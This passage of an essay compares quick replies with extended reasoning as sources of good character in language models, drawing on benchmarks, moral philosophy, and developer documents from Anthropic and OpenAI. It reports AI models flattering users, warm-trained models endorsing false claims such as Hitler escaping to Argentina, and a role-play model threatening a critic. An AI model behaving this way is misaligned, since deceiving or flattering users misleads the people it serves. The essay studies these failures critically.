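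| Model | CharacterBench average | Empathy in replies | SocialBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | 3.19 | 2.43 | 57.2 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 3.57 | 2.65 | 61.1 |
| Thinking suppressed | 3.49 | 2.93 | 59.2 |
| Short fixed trace | 3.51 | 3.01 | 59.9 |
| Prolonged thinking | 3.05 | 2.53 | 61.5 |
| Role-aware reasoning | 3.69 | 2.79 | 65.4 |

Role-aware reasoning had the best overall score on both tests. Prolonged thinking did no harm on the multiple-choice questions but made the written replies much worse, mainly because the model stopped behaving like its character and lost track of the conversation. Multiple-choice questions alone would not have revealed this problem.

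The first stage of training mattered more than the second. Leaving out the first stage lowered the CharacterBench average to 3.49, and leaving out the second, the style training, lowered it to 3.60.

Thinking in character made the model better at only some social tasks. Most of its gain on SocialBench came from questions about how a given character would behave in a group. On questions about a speaker's psychological state, it scored 35.2, compared with 43.8 for ordinary reasoning. Its replies were also less empathetic than those of the ordinary reasoning model with little or no thinking.

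A model that thinks in character will only be as kind as the character. In one example, the model convincingly plays an arrogant shop owner who calls a critic a lowly employee and threatens to make them regret speaking up.

### Content and length

The content of a model's thinking seems to matter more than its length. The best evidence comes from comparing role-aware reasoning with reasoning prolonged by inserted words. GPT-4o rated their traces about equally long-winded (1.81 and 1.86 out of 5 for conciseness), but role-aware reasoning scored 3.69 on CharacterBench and prolonged reasoning scored 3.05. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two models had different training and the inserted words forced one of them to continue after it had finished.

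Wang, Chong and colleagues found a smaller difference with prompts alone. Asking an untrained Qwen2.5-7B to reason before replying lowered its goal score on the hard set from 5.90 to 5.54. Asking it to think, choose a strategy and then reply using that strategy kept the score at 5.91. The second prompt avoided the drop, but the model didn't meaningfully improve until it was trained.

Comparing the four modes can't separate the effect of content from that of length, because each deeper mode adds both new steps and more tokens. Making the thinking shorter without changing its content had mixed results. A method designed to trim mathematical reasoning cut Qwen to 280 tokens per turn, but its goal score fell to 6.91, lower than when it always replied immediately. The same method cut Llama to 162 tokens. Llama used 581 tokens under AMPO, and the extra thinking raised its goal score from 7.49 to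 8.06 but barely changed its average across the seven dimensions (3.67 to 3.68).

The length of the reasoning trace can still matter when the aim is to respond to someone's feelings, since the most empathetic replies in the role-play experiment followed a short fixed trace. Researchers could control for length by giving one model equally long traces, some about reaching a goal and others about how the listener will take the reply. They could then ask the recipients which replies they preferred.

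## What does this mean for building a model with good character?

A developer who wants a model with good character probably has to train and test both its quick replies and its reasoning. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person's character shows in what they notice and do straight away or in their ability to reflect and correct a bad first impulse.

### Character in the immediate response

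Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that anyone can get angry, but that it is hard to be angry with the right person, to the right degree, at the right time and for the right reason. He thought no rule could settle such matters in advance, because situations differ in too many details. A good person therefore needs practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for and to act on it. A colleague with practical wisdom would notice the tiredness in "it's been a long week" without going through a list of signs.

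Aristotle also thought that surprises are especially revealing of character. He considered it braver to stay calm in a sudden danger than in an expected one, because people caught by surprise have no time to calculate how to behave and can only act on the character they already have.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, developed a modern version of this idea, with five stages in learning a skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an expert simply responds to the road. In one demonstration, a chess master had to add up numbers read aloud about once a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still played well against a slightly weaker master, so he can't have needed much conscious analysis.

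In *What Is Morality?* (1990), the brothers argued that ethical skill develops in the same way. They said mature people mostly respond well without consulting principles, and deliberate when a situation is unfamiliar or their intuitions conflict. One weakness of the comparison is that chess players soon find out when they have made a bad move. Someone who comforts people badly may never hear about it, and could become quick and confident without getting good at it.

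Bernard Williams objected to some moral reasoning even when it leads to the right action. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams wrote that the man has "one thought too many" if he thinks both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this. His wife might reasonably have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

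Experiments suggest that ordinary people also treat speed as evidence of character. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, asked participants to judge people who made a moral or immoral choice, such as returning or keeping a lost wallet. Participants thought better of someone who did the right thing quickly than of someone who did it after long thought, and worse of someone who did the wrong thing quickly. They took a fast decision to mean that the person felt no conflicting motives.

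*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether such judgements are correct. Players could pay to help a stranger, and could check the cost first. Other players then decided how much money to entrust to them. Those who helped without checking received more trust and returned more of the money. But players were less likely to check the cost when they knew others would find out, so people can also skip the calculation to make a good impression.

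### Character that needs reflection

Both sides can cite Aristotle. He described the practically wise person as someone who deliberates well, and defined virtue as a disposition to choose, where choosing normally follows deliberation.

Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), accepts that virtue resembles a skill but argues that a skill is more than a set of fast, reliable responses. A pianist plays too quickly to think about each note, yet the playing remains intelligent because the pianist can adjust, improve and explain it. Annas contrasts this with routine, such as driving the same way to work every day. A learner who only copies a teacher acquires a routine. To do well in new situations, the learner needs to know why the teacher does things that way, so skill involves giving and understanding reasons.

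People also need reasons because they learn their first responses from families and societies with faults. Someone who grew up among snobs may, without thinking, be gracious to a surgeon and rude to a cleaner. The rudeness is immediate and sincere, and only reflection is likely to correct it. Flattery can be just as immediate. When a friend asks about a dull novel they spent years writing, the first words that come to mind may be "I loved it".

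The two views conflict less than they seem to, because speed is good evidence of character when someone is deciding whether to do the decent thing, but poor evidence when they are working out how to do it. A man who spends an hour deciding whether to return a wallet was evidently tempted to keep it. If he spends an hour working out how to tell his brother that their father is ill, that is no reason to doubt his love for his brother. Williams's example is of the first kind, since the husband's extra thought is about whether he may save his wife.

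### What carries over to a model

Training produced both a model's quick replies and its reasoning, so turning thinking off doesn't reveal a more natural character. A person's quick response is revealing because the person had no time to calculate an advantage. In Qwen3, turning thinking off selects a way of replying that Alibaba's team trained partly on different examples.

Speed is also a poor signal of a model's character. The players in Jordan's experiment took a risk when they helped without checking the cost, but a model with thinking turned off takes no such risk, because someone else chose the setting. And a model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about a message on a lost wallet hasn't necessarily been tempted, since reasoning models often write at length about easy questions.

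Quick generosity doesn't prove good character either. GPT-4o contributed to the shared pot far more often when it answered directly than when it reasoned first. Its first impulse may have been generous and then corrupted by reasoning, or it may have contributed without taking in the payoffs. If it didn't take in the payoffs, we can infer little from its quick answer about how it would treat a partner when generosity meant giving something up.

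Williams's objection is about motives, and it's unclear whether models have motives in the sense he meant, but a weaker version still applies. Suppose a user writes that their father has died, and the trace reads "the guidelines recommend expressing empathy here". A reply based on that thought may well sound like someone complying with guidelines. However, people don't seem to mind all visible deliberation, since those who watched a chatbot apparently think about their feelings rated it more empathetic. Those thoughts were about the person rather than what the model was supposed to do.

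Annas's argument applies more easily to models. They learn from human writing, which is full of prejudice and flattery, so some of their quick responses will need correcting. Thinking reduced the stereotypes in Claude Opus 4.1's answers, for example. But a model can also reason its way into agreeing with a user, so we should judge the conclusions it reaches as well as whether it reasons.

### What developers say they want

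Anthropic mostly favours judgement over rules. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from the model. In its summary of the document, Anthropic says it wants the model to be good and wise, and to show "skill, judgment, nuance, and sensitivity" when it makes real decisions. An earlier constitution listed separate principles. Anthropic explains its reasons in the new one, because it thinks a model that understands them will cope better with situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic keeps a few fixed rules for the most dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons.

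An analysis in Lawfare identifies this approach with Aristotle's practical wisdom and notes that Amanda Askell, who led the work, has a doctorate in moral philosophy. The emphasis on reasons also resembles Annas's account of how people learn a skill. Anthropic wants Claude to reason carefully about the values at stake when it tries to avoid harm, not only to respond immediately.

Claude uses the constitution to write example conversations and rank possible replies, and Anthropic trains later models on the results. Askell had earlier confirmed, in a statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that Anthropic trained Claude on a version of the document, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples. So the character Anthropic describes could in principle shape quick replies as well as reasoning, though Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour won't always match the description.

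OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's constitution is the Model Spec. OpenAI wrote it mainly for people to read, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says a model may adjust its tone to hints in the conversation, but the conversation's mood shouldn't make it less truthful or objective. It should relax those standards only if someone explicitly asks, as a user might when requesting a one-sided speech.

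The February 2025 version of the Spec set a default style that OpenAI described as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values (faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care) and dropped most of its detailed style advice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer, and care includes attending to people's circumstances and following social norms.

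Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objected to part of this change. The new version removed kindness and the instructions to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI described as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz replied that loving humanity is not a style. This is a fair point about character, because a writer can change style from one message to the next, but someone who is kind only when the reader seems to like it isn't kind. OpenAI could answer that "care" includes much of what was removed.

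The new Spec, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, also gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. OpenAI says the model can mention this and help the user think it over, but shouldn't act as if the user had already decided against sending it. To do this tactfully, a model has to think beyond the literal request without substituting its own judgement for the user's.

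OpenAI has also trained models to reason explicitly about rules. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave a reasoning model the relevant safety rules and a user's request, and collected reasoning traces that applied the rules well. They then removed the rules from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on those traces, so it learned to recall the rules by itself. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a second model that could see the rules judged the answers. The trained models refused more disguised harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

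A model arguably shouldn't need to consult its rules before answering a grieving user. But consulting them helps when a user hides a dangerous purpose behind an innocent story, because the user is trying to manipulate the model's first impression. OpenAI now says that deliberative alignment helps but is "not a complete solution", since a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. It also says that personality and safety limits often need different training techniques.

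Both companies admit that their models fall short of these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how models should behave, and found gaps of up to 20% in how consistently the models followed them. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being "rationally optimistic" by promising things nobody could guarantee. Telling the bereaved user "There was nothing you could have done" would be a similar failure.

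### Warmth at the expense of accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a developer can make a model warmer without also changing its judgement. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot and told GPT-4o to make the chatbot's replies warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with the original model.

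The test questions had clear answers and covered medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models made more mistakes on all four. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average for every subject, so about 7 points is a better summary for plain questions.

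The damage depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sad users therefore got some of the worst information. In an example from *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), a user suggests that Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model says Hitler killed himself in Berlin. The warm model invites the user to explore "this intriguing piece of history together" and says declassified documents support the idea.

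General damage from fine-tuning is an unlikely explanation. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but the average effect fell only to 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

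Warmth and accuracy may still be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm by using validating language as well as empathy and informality, and a model trained to validate people will probably agree with them more. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect. They suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. All five models date from 2024 and have no thinking mode, so the study can't show whether thinking would have prevented the mistakes.

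The result casts doubt on how well OpenAI's distinction between tone and truthfulness can work in practice, because a change meant to affect only style may also make the model less truthful. When the researchers asked for warmth in the prompt instead of training for it, the drop in accuracy was smaller and less consistent, but it still reached 14 points in one model when users stated wrong beliefs. A model that picks up a friendly tone from the conversation might lose some accuracy in the same way, though the study didn't test that.

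### Practical consequences

The recommendations below are inferences from this evidence. No experiment has tested them as a programme.

Developers should test character with thinking on and off, using the same messages and human judges who don't know which mode produced each reply. For models that always think, the nearest substitute is to compare the lowest and highest effort levels. The judges should compare the two replies to each message as well as the averages. If a model is honest with the bereaved user only when it thinks, its honesty depends on a step it may skip. If it is kind only when it doesn't think, the trace may show what went wrong. A model that fails in both modes probably needs different training rather than a different thinking budget.

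The messages should include the awkward combinations from the warmth study. Testing only neutral questions would have missed much of the harm, and testing only tone would have made the warm models look like an improvement.

Developers should train the quick reply as well as the trace. Models that decide when to think may answer a short, chatty message at once, and tone often matters most in such messages. Training on thoughtful traces won't necessarily improve those replies. Developers could let the model think carefully about how its reply will affect the reader, have people select the best replies, and then train the model to give similar ones without thinking. Annas's pianist learns in much the same way, first working through a passage slowly and with reasons, and later playing it without stopping to think.

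For tone and tact, the reward should depend on how the reply reads to the person who receives it. A tidy trace that mentions empathy is worth little if the reply sounds like a leaflet. But a reward based only on the recipient's feelings would encourage flattery. Suppose judges score three replies to the bereaved user out of ten for kindness and for truth:

| Reply | Kindness | Truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
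| "There was nothing you could have done." | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| "Yes, a week of chest pain needs urgent attention." | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Admits that a doctor might have helped, and explains why the user isn't to blame | 8 | 9 | 17 |

These scores are invented, but they show the problem. A reward for kindness alone favours the falsehood, and a reward for truth alone doesn't separate the cruel reply from the tactful one. Adding the two scores could still favour a very kind falsehood, so a developer might require a minimum score for truth before counting kindness. It would also help to ask recipients again some weeks later. The students who chose posters after analysing their reasons were less happy with their choices later, and people may likewise change their minds about a reply that comforted them at the time.

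Finally, models should keep thinking when the stakes or the pressure to agree are high. Thinking made most models less likely to give in to a user who had a fact wrong. But a high-stakes message can look easy. "Feeling low this week. I've stopped taking my heart tablets, I don't think I need them" is so short and casual that a model that thinks only about hard problems might send a few sympathetic words. The message combines sadness with a possibly dangerous belief, much like the messages on which the warm models did worst. The decision to think should therefore depend on what could happen if the reply is wrong, as well as on how difficult the question looks.

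Reflection alone won't protect against flattery on personal questions, because thinking made some models more likely to adopt the user's view on matters of judgement. Willison quotes Anthropic figures that show flattery in 25% of conversations where people asked Claude for guidance about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. For such questions, a model could first work out what it would advise if it didn't know which answer the user wanted, and only then consider how to say it tactfully.
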